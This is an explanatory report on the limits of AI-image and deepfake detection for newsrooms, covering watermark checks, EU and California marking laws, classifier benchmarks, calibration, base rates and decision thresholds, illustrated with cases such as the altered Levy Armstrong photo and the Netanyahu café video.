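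What went wrong with the altered White House photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest is less clear. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three checks through Gemini on 22 January 2026. For the first, reporters uploaded three images: the picture the White House had posted on X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the earlier version in which she was not crying. According to Gemini's response, SynthID showed that Google's AI had probably made or modified the first two, and the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on that response.

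Google then said it couldn't reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. On a third try less than an hour later, Gemini said that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image.

The second answer was a chatbot error regardless of what the detector had found, because Gemini described the wrong expression. The first and third answers conflict about the detector's result. The detector should give the same file the same score every time, which suggests that Gemini misreported at least one result, unless Google changed the detector that afternoon or the files differed slightly. The Intercept pointed out that the public had no easy way to look for the mark except through Google's own tool. The publication could not tell whether the first check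 was a false positive or the last was a false negative. Its reporters had also not kept the exact wording of their first question, which Google repeatedly asked for.

The story had depended on Gemini to establish whether Google's AI had made the alteration, though the alteration itself was never in doubt. A newsroom can now check the file on the website instead of asking the chatbot. It should still save the file, the result and the time of the check in case somebody asks for them.

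Bypassing the chatbot doesn't help if the detector is wrong. Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Unlike Schenk, Full Fact had not made the pictures, so it relied partly on the word of people with a reason to say they were genuine. Somebody in a politician's office might also have used an AI editing tool without mentioning it. But the update suggests that at least some of the results were false alarms. The five cases show that this can happen with ordinary political photographs, but they are too few to show how often it does.

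### Edited with AI does not mean false

Even when the website correctly detects a watermark, it doesn't distinguish between a picture generated entirely by AI and a photograph that somebody edited with it. Constantin notes that Google's sample result uses the phrase "made or edited" and warns that the file may have changed since. A witness might use an AI tool to brighten a dark photo of a fire or to hide a child's face. A watermark on that photo wouldn't disprove the fire, just as the AI-enhanced frame from Minneapolis didn't disprove the shooting.

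According to Google's help page, a very small edit may leave no detectable mark. The detector may therefore miss a change to a few words on a protester's sign, even though that change could reverse the picture's meaning. It may also find a mark in a photo whose owner only replaced a dull sky. The detector can measure the trace that the AI left in the pixels, but a large trace doesn't necessarily mean that the edit changed what the picture shows about the event.

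For video and audio, the detector reports which segments have a watermark. This shows an editor where to look, but Google cautions that a flagged portion of a video may not have the watermark throughout. An AI-made title card at the start of a genuine clip could be enough to produce a positive result.

The sensible response to a mark is therefore to ask the sender what they did to the picture and request the original camera file. If that file exists and has no mark, the journalist can compare the two and see what changed. If the sender can't produce it, the picture is unsuitable as evidence of the event, though the event may still have happened.

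### The marking duties now in force

Most companies added watermarks voluntarily, but EU law now requires some form of marking. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the providers of AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. EBU Spotlight describes the rule too broadly when it tells newsrooms that since 2 August 2026 all AI-generated or modified content in the European Union must have a label. Generators already on the market may have had extra time, because the European Commission proposed a later deadline for them in November 2025.

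The same article also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. The Act's definition of these users excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, such as someone who posts a fake riot photo for fun.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since the same day in August, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It covers generators that are available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and offer the public a free detection tool. This may be partly why several companies released detectors in the summer of 2026. From January 2027, under an amendment passed in 2025, large platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. If platforms comply, more files from witnesses should reach newsrooms with their original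 signed records intact.

Neither law requires every provider to use the same watermark, and neither can add a mark to pictures made before it applied. A small generator may fall below California's threshold, and somebody running an open model on their own computer can skip the step that adds the mark. The laws should raise the share of AI-made pictures that a detector can recognise, but the people who most want to deceive a newsroom are also the most likely to choose a generator that leaves no mark.

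## Classifiers that estimate whether media is AI-made

When a picture has no signed record or watermark, software can examine only the picture itself. Classifiers are built for this case and need no cooperation from the company behind the generator, so they can return a score for almost any file. Their accuracy varies enormously with the kind of file.

### How a classifier learns

Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, describe a typical case in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*. They used a public collection of webcam videos. Roughly half showed real people talking, and the rest were deepfakes, in which AI had altered, replaced or animated somebody's face. They cropped the faces from the frames to make about 380,000 training pictures, each marked "real" or "fake".

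The team started with a network that could already recognise everyday objects. During training, a program feeds the network a picture, compares the network's score with the label and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, then repeats this many thousands of times. The team randomly flipped, cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures to keep the network from memorising them. They then tested it on people who were not in the training set.

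Nobody tells the network which features to use. It can use anything that separates the two groups, and many generators do leave traces. A generator often works on a small or compact version of an image and then enlarges it, and the enlargement leaves faint, regular patterns in the fine detail. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, measured such patterns by removing the noise from each image x, subtracting this clean copy D(x) from the original and keeping what was left. They then applied a Fourier transform, F, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each spacing, and averaged the result over all I images:

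S = (1/I) Σ |F(xᵢ − D(xᵢ))|²

What the pictures depict largely averages out, and patterns that many of them share remain.

The network can also learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. If most of the fakes in a training set are one size and most of the photographs another, the network can tell them apart by size alone. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) notes that compression and resolution offered such shortcuts in GenImage, a widely used collection of millions of images. A classifier that relies on size, for example, does well on images that share the training set's pattern but can label a real photograph fake because it is the same size as the training fakes.

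### From scores to AUC

Most classifiers give a file a score between 0 and 1, or a percentage, and report the file as AI-made if the score is above a cut-off, usually 0.5. Researchers often summarise a classifier's results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 means that every fake scores higher than every genuine item, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

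Suppose a classifier gives three fakes the scores 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30, and three genuine photos 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a genuine photo. The exception is the fake at 0.30 against the photo at 0.35. The AUC is therefore high, at 8/9 or 0.89, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the classifier catches only one of the three fakes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.38 would catch a second without flagging a genuine photo, and lowering it to 0.25 would catch all three but also flag one genuine photo.

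An editor who sees only the verdict relies on the vendor's cut-off, where the classifier can perform much worse than its AUC suggests. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can also mislead because it depends on the proportion of fakes in the test.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Researchers used to test detectors mostly on fakes made in laboratories, and the detectors often had AUCs close to 1, the perfect score. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The items came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists that later opened to the public. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for visible signs of AI, and they left out any they couldn't classify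 as real or fake.

On this material, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. A detector whose AUC falls by half from near 1 does no better than chance. Commercial tools did better, and the best classified 82% of the images correctly. Chandra and colleagues argue that software should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy, because the labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they double-checked.

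These figures are now a historical baseline, since the fakes are from 2024 and the commercial tools from December of that year. The collection is also harder to judge than a newsroom's ordinary intake, because people submitted items they found difficult. The researchers removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the results offer little evidence of how well classifiers handle a picture of a burning building or a flooded street.

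Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) showed in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that part of the gap between open-source and commercial tools came from poor tuning. They retested one of the simplest approaches in the original study, a network trained on ordinary images with one added layer that answers "real" or "fake". This approach had reached 63% accuracy, barely better than the 61% for always answering "fake". Changing the training settings, especially how fast the network learned, raised accuracy to 81% on 789 test images, with an AUC of 0.89.

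The remaining gap of one percentage point amounts to about eight images. But the comparison favours the retuned model, because it was trained on the other 60% of the same collection, which included fakes from the same year and sources as the test images. The commercial companies had not seen the collection. A newsroom's tool is rarely trained on images so similar to the ones it has to check.

Castaneda and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most affected each network's score. Different networks relied on different areas even when they gave the same answer; one often depended on the nose and mouth, another on the eyes. A detection tool's heat map therefore shows what influenced the score, but a bright patch over someone's mouth doesn't establish that anyone altered the mouth.

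Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, tested an April 2026 version of its product on the same collection. It had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video. When they set the cut-off so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine items, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. A vendor has little reason to understate its own results, so an editor who can tolerate very few false alarms should expect to miss many fakes as difficult as these.

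### Compressed and shrunken copies

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, including many of the traces an AI generator leaves. A fake can therefore lose those traces when a social media platform compresses it, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025), at the identity-verification company Sumsub, tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 face-swap images they had made with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper. The best detector had an AUC of 0.955 on the SimSwap images. Moderate JPEG compression lowered this to 0.855, and shrinking the fakes to at most 128 pixels lowered it to 0.386. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the fakes as less likely to be fake than the genuine photos.

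Another detector seemed to improve with compression, from 0.797 to 0.881. Pirogov and Artemev explain that it was treating compression itself as a sign of a fake. This helped in their test because they had compressed only the fakes. In a newsroom it would often lead to wrong results, because most genuine pictures from social media are compressed too. In a separate test with only real faces, most of the six detectors frequently gave the photos scores close to 1.

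BitMind's newer system did better on the same images, with an average AUC of 0.936 on the originals and 0.799 after shrinking. The drop is smaller but still considerable, which is another reason to test the witness's original file.

### Political fakes and pictures without faces

Lin and colleagues tested 12 detectors from universities and three from a US military research programme. The test set had 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents between 2018 and September 2025, most of them American, and included genuine pictures that people had wrongly called fake. The highest AUC was 0.748 on images and 0.737 on video.

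The commercial tools varied widely in accuracy. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of the images correctly, while two others got fewer than half right. The researchers compared the tools with a dummy program that always answers "fake", which scored 86% on the images because most of them were fake. The published results imply about 200 fake images and 32 genuine ones, although the paper's stated totals differ slightly. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat the dummy program, and none of the three video tools did.

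One of those four was Incode, which correctly classified 91% of the images it accepted but had an AUC of only 0.527. Its scores barely distinguished real from fake, and its accuracy came mostly from answering "fake" in a collection that was mostly fake. In a newsroom where most submissions are genuine, a detector that usually answers "fake" would mislabel many real images.

The test is a little unfair to the tools because Lin and colleagues also counted hand-edited photos, memes and cartoons as fake. A tool designed to detect only AI is correct when it finds none in a hand-edited photo.

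Incode, a face detector for identity checks, rejects pictures in which it finds no face or only a very small one. Many university detectors have a similar limitation because their developers trained them on faces. To use them, the researchers cut the faces out of each picture and took the highest face score as the score for the whole picture. Such a detector never examines the smoke behind a crowd or the weapon in somebody's hand. It is also more likely to raise a false alarm when the crowd is large, since one misjudged face is enough.

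Detectors that examine only faces leave a serious gap for eyewitness media. Lin and colleagues give the example of a fake picture of a stolen ballot box, which such a detector can't assess. Other detectors score the whole frame, so a newsroom should find out which kind it has before testing a picture of an explosion.

### Fakes from newer generators

Even a classifier that examines the whole frame is trained on the output of generators that existed at the time. Richings and colleagues measured how classifiers perform on newer generators, using two versions of their webcam collection made with different deepfake tools. They estimate that the versions are about six months of progress apart.

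The classifier trained on the older version caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version's test set but only 64.2% of the newer fakes, and its AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.902. Better fakes explain only part of the drop, because the newer version also included a type missing from the older one, faces animated from a single still image. A newsroom would still face both better fakes and new types of fakes at once.

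False alarms hardly changed, rising from about 3% to 4% of genuine videos. Staff using the tool would therefore have had little reason to suspect that it was missing fakes. When the team instead trained a classifier on the newer version and tested it on the older one, it caught 97.8% of the fakes but flagged about 24% of the genuine videos, which showed different people from those in its training set.

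Retraining helps detectors recognise images from newer generators. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's image detector on the same pictures from recent generators, and the AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for January 2026 and 0.902 for April. The developers had trained the later versions on other output from those generators, so the gain doesn't show that the detector can recognise unfamiliar fakes. On fakes made in June and July, after the April version was finished, that version caught 92% of images and 80% of videos. This second test included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

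The same detector's performance varied by generator. In a test on 21 image generators, its AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for Hourglass, which produces pixels directly and skips the usual step of decoding a compact version of the image. Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relied partly on traces from that step. This explanation is incomplete, because the detector also caught images from two older types of generator that lack the step. An editor looking at an unknown picture can't tell whether it came from one of those 18 generators or from one, like Hourglass, that the detector handles less well.

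### The same tools on harder pictures

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) tested 36 models on the same 79 fake and 21 genuine images. The fakes were chosen to be difficult and included near-identical face swaps, stills from video generators and real photos edited with a phone's AI tools. Of the 100 images, 78 were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. These are the results for the five commercial services.

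| Service | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Hive and Reality Defender ranked the images about equally well, but Hive caught 30% of the fakes and Reality Defender 84%. This is because Hive scored more of the fakes below the cut-off of 0.5, as in the example with six pictures. Someone with a large set of labelled pictures could find a better cut-off for Hive, but few newsrooms have such a set, and that cut-off might not work for newer fakes.

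Accuracy was again misleading. One open-source model was right about 81 of the 100 images, but it flagged almost everything as fake, including all 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 genuine pictures.

Hive missed 70% of the fake images in Deshmukh and colleagues' test, compared with 18.5% of the fake political images in Lin and colleagues' test the previous September. Hive may have changed between the tests, but the pictures were also very different. Neither figure measures Hive's general accuracy. Deshmukh and colleagues call their set a stress test, and it is too small to predict error rates in ordinary use.

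The hardest fakes to detect were real photographs with a small AI edit. Most of such a picture is genuine, which lowers the score for the whole image. BitMind's detector had the same weakness. At the usual cut-off, it caught between 41% and 53% of the fakes from four programs that can fill in part of a photo, compared with 100% for two generators that make whole images. The AUC for the partial edits was still at least 0.98, so the detector nearly always scored edited photos higher than real ones, but many of them fell below the cut-off.

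It is also unclear what the benchmarks measure. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a simple classifier to a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to detect fakes. They left the model unchanged, and the classifier computed only one weighted sum of its outputs. On a large benchmark of AI-made video, this reached an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialist detector, and beat eight of the top ten detectors.

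So a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific about forgery, since a classifier using general knowledge of what videos look like can score nearly as high. This needn't matter to a newsroom if the method works on the newsroom's own material, but it may not. An average over 31 generators doesn't show how widely the simple classifier's results varied. Its AUC was 1.00 on Open-Sora, the only generator in its training set, and 0.63 on Wan, another generator.

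### Tests by journalists

Journalists have run smaller tests with pictures closer to their own work. In February 2026, reporters ran more than 1,000 scans through over a dozen detectors and chatbots for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* Many of the tools recognised a simple ChatGPT image of two people laughing. They had more trouble with an image of an invented seaside port, perhaps because developers had trained some of them mainly on faces to prevent fraud.

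Few of the tools could check video, and those that could had mixed results. Seven could check audio, and the best two still confidently identified AI-made recordings after the reporters had heavily altered them. Overall, the tools did better with real images than with fake ones, but most missed AI edits to real photos, including the White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Three months later, a test of five tools seemed to suggest the opposite. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, took 15 real pictures related to the Iran war from Reuters, the Associated Press, newspapers and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two more versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the picture's meaning,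 for example by adding a missile strike on a ship. The table shows how many pictures out of 15 each tool classified as AI-made.

| Tool | Real | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard gives Hive's result for heavy edits as nine pictures and also as 73.33%, which would be 11. Either would leave it behind ScamAI.

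The tools wrongly flagged real pictures as AI-made in 10 of 75 verdicts, a false-alarm rate of 13.33%, with rates for individual tools ranging from 0% to 40%. Such errors are a serious problem for a news organisation, and people already exploit them. For example, X users cited Hive's score to dismiss a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

The Times and NewsGuard tests conflict less than they seem to, because in both the tools were wrong more often about fake or heavily edited images than about real ones. In NewsGuard's test, about a quarter of the verdicts on heavily edited pictures were wrong, roughly twice the rate for real ones. NewsGuard drew attention to the false alarms because they can discredit true reports. Six of the 10 false alarms came from ScamAI.

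The choice of pictures probably mattered too. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, resizing, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false alarms, and that war photos often have several of these. ScamAI and AI or Not also mentioned low resolution or poor image quality. Vendors have an interest in blaming the picture, but the Sumsub tests independently support some of these claims. NewsGuard also used the free or cheapest version of each tool.

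The table suggests a trade-off, since the two tools with no false alarms were also the weakest on heavy edits. Their lack of false alarms is encouraging but is based on only 15 real pictures. A tool that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 15.

Running several tools doesn't necessarily settle whether an image is AI-made. At least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so a newsroom that ran all five would usually have had a verdict to support whatever it already suspected.

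### Real events in AI-enhanced pictures

Some of this disagreement was about what counts as AI-made. The 15 lightly edited pictures showed real scenes, as did the enhanced frame from Minneapolis, but a tool that flagged the 15 was right that AI had altered them. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that his company's tool classifies a real photo as manipulated if it finds any AI filter. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag only images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited. The two tools can therefore give opposite answers about the same photo while both working as intended.

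AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a picture for which both "AI-made" and "not AI-made" would be misleading labels. It showed an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and AFP's fact-checkers found Google's watermark in the file. But the event appears to have been real. A video showed the same scene, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and there were reports that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three American warplanes.

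AFP then found a blurry but otherwise identical earlier version on Telegram, which detection tools classified as real. Somebody had probably used AI to sharpen it, which would mean the software invented the detail in the pilot's face. The enhanced picture shows roughly what happened, but it isn't reliable for identifying him.

A picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, after Iranian strikes on 1 March, also had Google's watermark and came from a real scene. The original showed a much smaller fire and column of smoke, so the AI version gave a false impression of how much damage the strikes had done.

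Both pictures show real events but were altered with AI. Labeling them "AI" is accurate but doesn't distinguish a sharpened face from an enlarged fire, while labeling them "real" would mean accepting the exaggerated fire. An editor needs to know what the AI changed and whether the report depends on that change. AFP could work this out because it had found the earlier versions. A newsroom that finds an earlier version can also publish it instead of the enhanced copy.

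## What a detector's score means

On 15 March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to answer rumours that he was dead. People ran the clip through Hive, a commercial detector, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. They shared the result as proof that he had been killed.

The video was genuine. PolitiFact reported in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) that the café posted its own pictures of the visit. The beams and shelves behind Netanyahu also matched a September 2025 video of the same room. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the clip, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Blachez and colleagues think that a filter or light edit slightly blurred the background, which triggered Hive's result. If so, Hive may have detected real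 editing, but that had no bearing on whether Netanyahu was alive.

Hive computed its score from the clip alone, without the café's pictures or the older video of the room. The score would mean a 96.9% chance that the clip was fake only if 96.9% of the files with that score, in a collection like the one the clip came from, were fake.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 files, 50 of them fake, with a detector that only flags or passes each file. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 13.33% of the genuine files, the average false-alarm rate in NewsGuard's test. It therefore flags 45 fakes and about 127 genuine files, so only 26% of the flagged files are fake.

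Bayes' rule gives the same answer as a formula:

P(fake | flag) = P(flag | fake) × P(fake) / [P(flag | fake) × P(fake) + P(flag | genuine) × P(genuine)]

P(fake) is the base rate, here 5%, and the vertical bar means "given". The table shows what happens when the false-alarm rate or the base rate changes while the detector still catches 90% of the fakes.

| Fakes among 1,000 files | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Chance that a flagged file is fake |
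|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.33% | 45 | 127 | 26% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9 or 10 | 83% |
| 500 | 13.33% | 450 | 67 | 87% |

When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few fakes. A detector that caught all 50 fakes but still flagged 13.33% of the genuine files would raise the share of flagged files that are fake only from 26% to 28%.

A pass is more reliable than a flag in the first example. The detector passes about 828 files, of which five, or 0.6%, are fake. But that share is low mostly because only 5% of the files were fake to begin with.

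### Calibration

A calibrated detector's score gives more information than a flag. About nine in ten of the files that the detector scores near 90% are fake. To test calibration, researchers sort labelled files into groups by score and plot the share of fakes in each group against the group's average score. On this chart, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated detector's points lie along the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that group were too high.

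Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and reality:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of fakes in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of files in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 60 files an average score of 10%, but 20% of them are fake. It gives another 40 files an average score of 90%, but 70% of them are fake. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Some researchers instead compare the detector's confidence in its verdicts with the share of verdicts that are right.

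A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 5% of a newsroom's files are fake, a program that scores every file at 5% has an ECE of zero but doesn't help separate the fakes from the genuine files. The Brier score penalises this failure as well as miscalibration. It is the average squared difference between each score and the truth (1 for a fake, 0 for a genuine file), so lower is better. A score of 0.969 on a genuine file contributes 0.94, close to the worst possible value of 1, while a score of 0.5 always contributes 0.25.

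Brier scores are comparable only between detectors tested on the same files. If 5% of the files are fake, a program that always answers 5% would get 0.0475, which looks excellent only because fakes are so rare.

### Why calibration fails on new files

A detector can be calibrated on one collection and badly wrong on another, because either the share of fakes or the kind of fakes has changed. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, derive both corrections from Bayes' rule. They write a detector's score for a picture x as f(x), the logarithm of the odds that x is fake. If the detector was right about its old collection, the correct value for a new one is

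f(x) + log [P_new(x | fake) / P_old(x | fake)] + log [new odds of fakery / old odds of fakery]

The last term corrects for the share of fakes. Suppose Hive's scores were perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the files were fake. A score of 96.9% would then mean odds of about 31 to 1 that a file is fake. In a newsroom with one fake for every 19 genuine files, the odds fall to 31/19, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. If Hive had been calibrated on the newsroom's own files, this correction would be a mistake, because the score would already reflect how rare fakes are there.

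The middle term corrects for a change in the kind of fakes. If a new generator doesn't leave the traces the detector learned to recognise, trace-free pictures are more common among fakes than before, and the detector scores such pictures too low. Yang and colleagues assume the shift is roughly the same for every fake. Adding one number to all the scores can then correct for both changes, and a small sample of local files is enough to estimate that number.

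They also assume that genuine pictures are like the ones the detector was trained on, which is doubtful if those were clean photographs and the newsroom receives screenshots of compressed video. Adding the same number to every score also can't improve the ranking, because a fake that scored below a genuine photo will still score below it.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors trained on face swaps against about 20 sets of fakes each. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their raw scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.58. Biswas then corrected one detector's scores using six types of face swap that it handled well, and applied the same correction to other fakes. The average ECE was 0.033 where the detector still separated real from fake well (AUC above 0.85), but 0.451 where its AUC was below 0.60. The scores were therefore least trustworthy on unfamiliar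 fakes, which are the ones newsrooms most need help with.

Recalibrating on about 100 labelled frames from the new source usually reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.03 and 0.05, but it didn't make the detector better at recognising fakes. On images from the generator PixArt, recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.024, yet the detector's AUC was only 0.433, which is worse than chance. A newsroom examining a single clip from an unknown generator doesn't have 100 labelled examples for recalibration.

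### How well calibrated current tools are

On standard tests, some detectors' confidence closely matches their accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between the two, of 0.014 for its own detector on a benchmark of celebrity face swaps, compared with 0.056 for an overconfident rival.

Eyewitness footage is usually rougher. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 95 detectors on 1,000 videos. Half were home recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices, and half were deepfakes of those recordings. The detectors were right 54% of the time. Their confidence averaged 81.5% when they were right and 79.8% when they were wrong, so it was almost useless for spotting errors. People watching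 the same videos were right 78% of the time, and their confidence averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong.

The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10 for the detectors on these videos, which doesn't fit its other figures. The detectors are about 81% confident on average but right 54% of the time, so their ECE must be at least 0.27. ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, and that average can't be smaller than the overall gap.

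Vision-language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots that accept pictures, vary even more. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 of them to judge whether each of 198 portraits was AI-generated and to state their confidence. Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 29 points higher than its accuracy, while that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was within 0.1 of a point of its accuracy. Claude Fable 5 had the best Brier score, 0.070, and Llama 4 Maverick had the worst, 0.437.

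But Claude Fable 5 also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. At that rate, in the newsroom with 50 fakes among 1,000 files, it would wrongly flag 216 real files. Even if it caught every fake, only 19% of its flags would be right. Good calibration on a balanced set of portraits wouldn't prevent this.

### Adding a second tool

A second detector helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first detector's, so that a false alarm or a miss by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely.

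In the first example there was one fake for every 19 genuine files. The detector is 6.75 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine file (90% divided by 13.33%), so a flag raises the odds that a file is fake from 1:19 to 6.75:19, which is the 26% chance in the table. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 6.75 again, to about 45.6:19, or a 71% chance. If the two detectors always make the same mistakes, the second flags the same 172 files and the chance stays at 26%.

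Real detectors fall in between. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three open-source classifiers on 2,000 AI images and 2,000 genuine photographs. The classifiers wrongly flagged 336, 110 and 1 of the genuine photographs. If these errors had been independent, at least two classifiers would have wrongly flagged the same photograph in about 19 cases, but they did so in 33.

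Requiring at least two tools to agree still greatly reduced false alarms. Ali added Hive and OpenAI's watermark checker for 400 of the images, bringing the total to five tools. At least one tool flagged 28% of the genuine photographs, but only 2% were flagged by two or more. The same requirement lowered the share of AI images caught from 98% to 91.5%. The watermark checker also found marks in images posted as early as 25 April 2026, so some ChatGPT pictures from before OpenAI's announcement in May do have one.

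These results may overstate the classifiers' accuracy. The genuine photographs were all uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, while the AI images came from X in April 2026. Old photographs may be easier to classify correctly as genuine than a compressed clip from a modern phone.

Agreement among detectors that a picture is genuine can be weak evidence too. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 638 real photographs and 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about events. For 37% of the AI images, at least 18 of the 24 detectors passed the image as real. Somebody had edited two parked vehicles out of one photograph and used it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the detectors both flagged the edited photograph and passed the original.

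Different kinds of tools caught some of each other's misses. Of 94 AI images that all ten conventional classifiers missed, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45. But a newsroom that flags a file whenever either tool does also gets false alarms from both. Adding a classifier to a general-purpose model typically caught about nine more of every 100 AI images and flagged nine more of every 100 real photographs. If 50 of 1,000 files were fake, the newsroom would catch about five more fakes and get about 86 more false alarms.

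People's errors may be more independent of a detector's. Postiglione and colleagues combined ratings from several people and, separately, from many detectors. On the home videos, people's eight confident errors were all fakes that they accepted, while the detectors' seven were all genuine videos that they rejected, so no video produced a confident error in both groups. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because with so few errors among hundreds of videos, chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

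The café's own pictures were a better second check on the Netanyahu video than another detector would have been. A blurred background might mislead several detectors in the same way, but it couldn't affect photographs someone else took of the visit.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a reliable probability doesn't tell an editor what to do, because that also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a file is fake. If the editor treats it as fake, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, since the decision is wrong only if the file is genuine. If the editor treats it as genuine, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Treating it as fake is the cheaper choice when

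p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Suppose an editor is deciding whether to declare publicly that a video of a killing is fake. If wrongly discrediting a real video would do nine times as much harm as failing to expose a fake, the declaration is justified only when the probability that the video is fake is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. But if a flag only leads to an extra hour of checking, and publishing a fake would do 19 times as much harm as losing that hour, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The 26% chance that the flagged file is fake is therefore high enough to justify the extra hour, but too low to justify the public declaration.

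This formula requires a calibrated probability that accounts for the newsroom's base rate. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the score is such a probability and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Lin and colleagues found that carefully tuning the cut-off could improve detectors' results on political fakes, but required more expertise than ordinary users have.

### Leaving a file undecided

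A detector can also abstain and leave the file to a person. If a human check costs C_check and settles the matter, it is worth making when C_check is less than the expected cost of each automatic decision, which is when p lies between C_check / C_miss and 1 − C_check / C_false alarm. If each kind of error costs ten times as much as a check, a person should examine every file with a probability between 10% and 90%. That includes the file with one flag (26%) and the file with two independent flags (71%).

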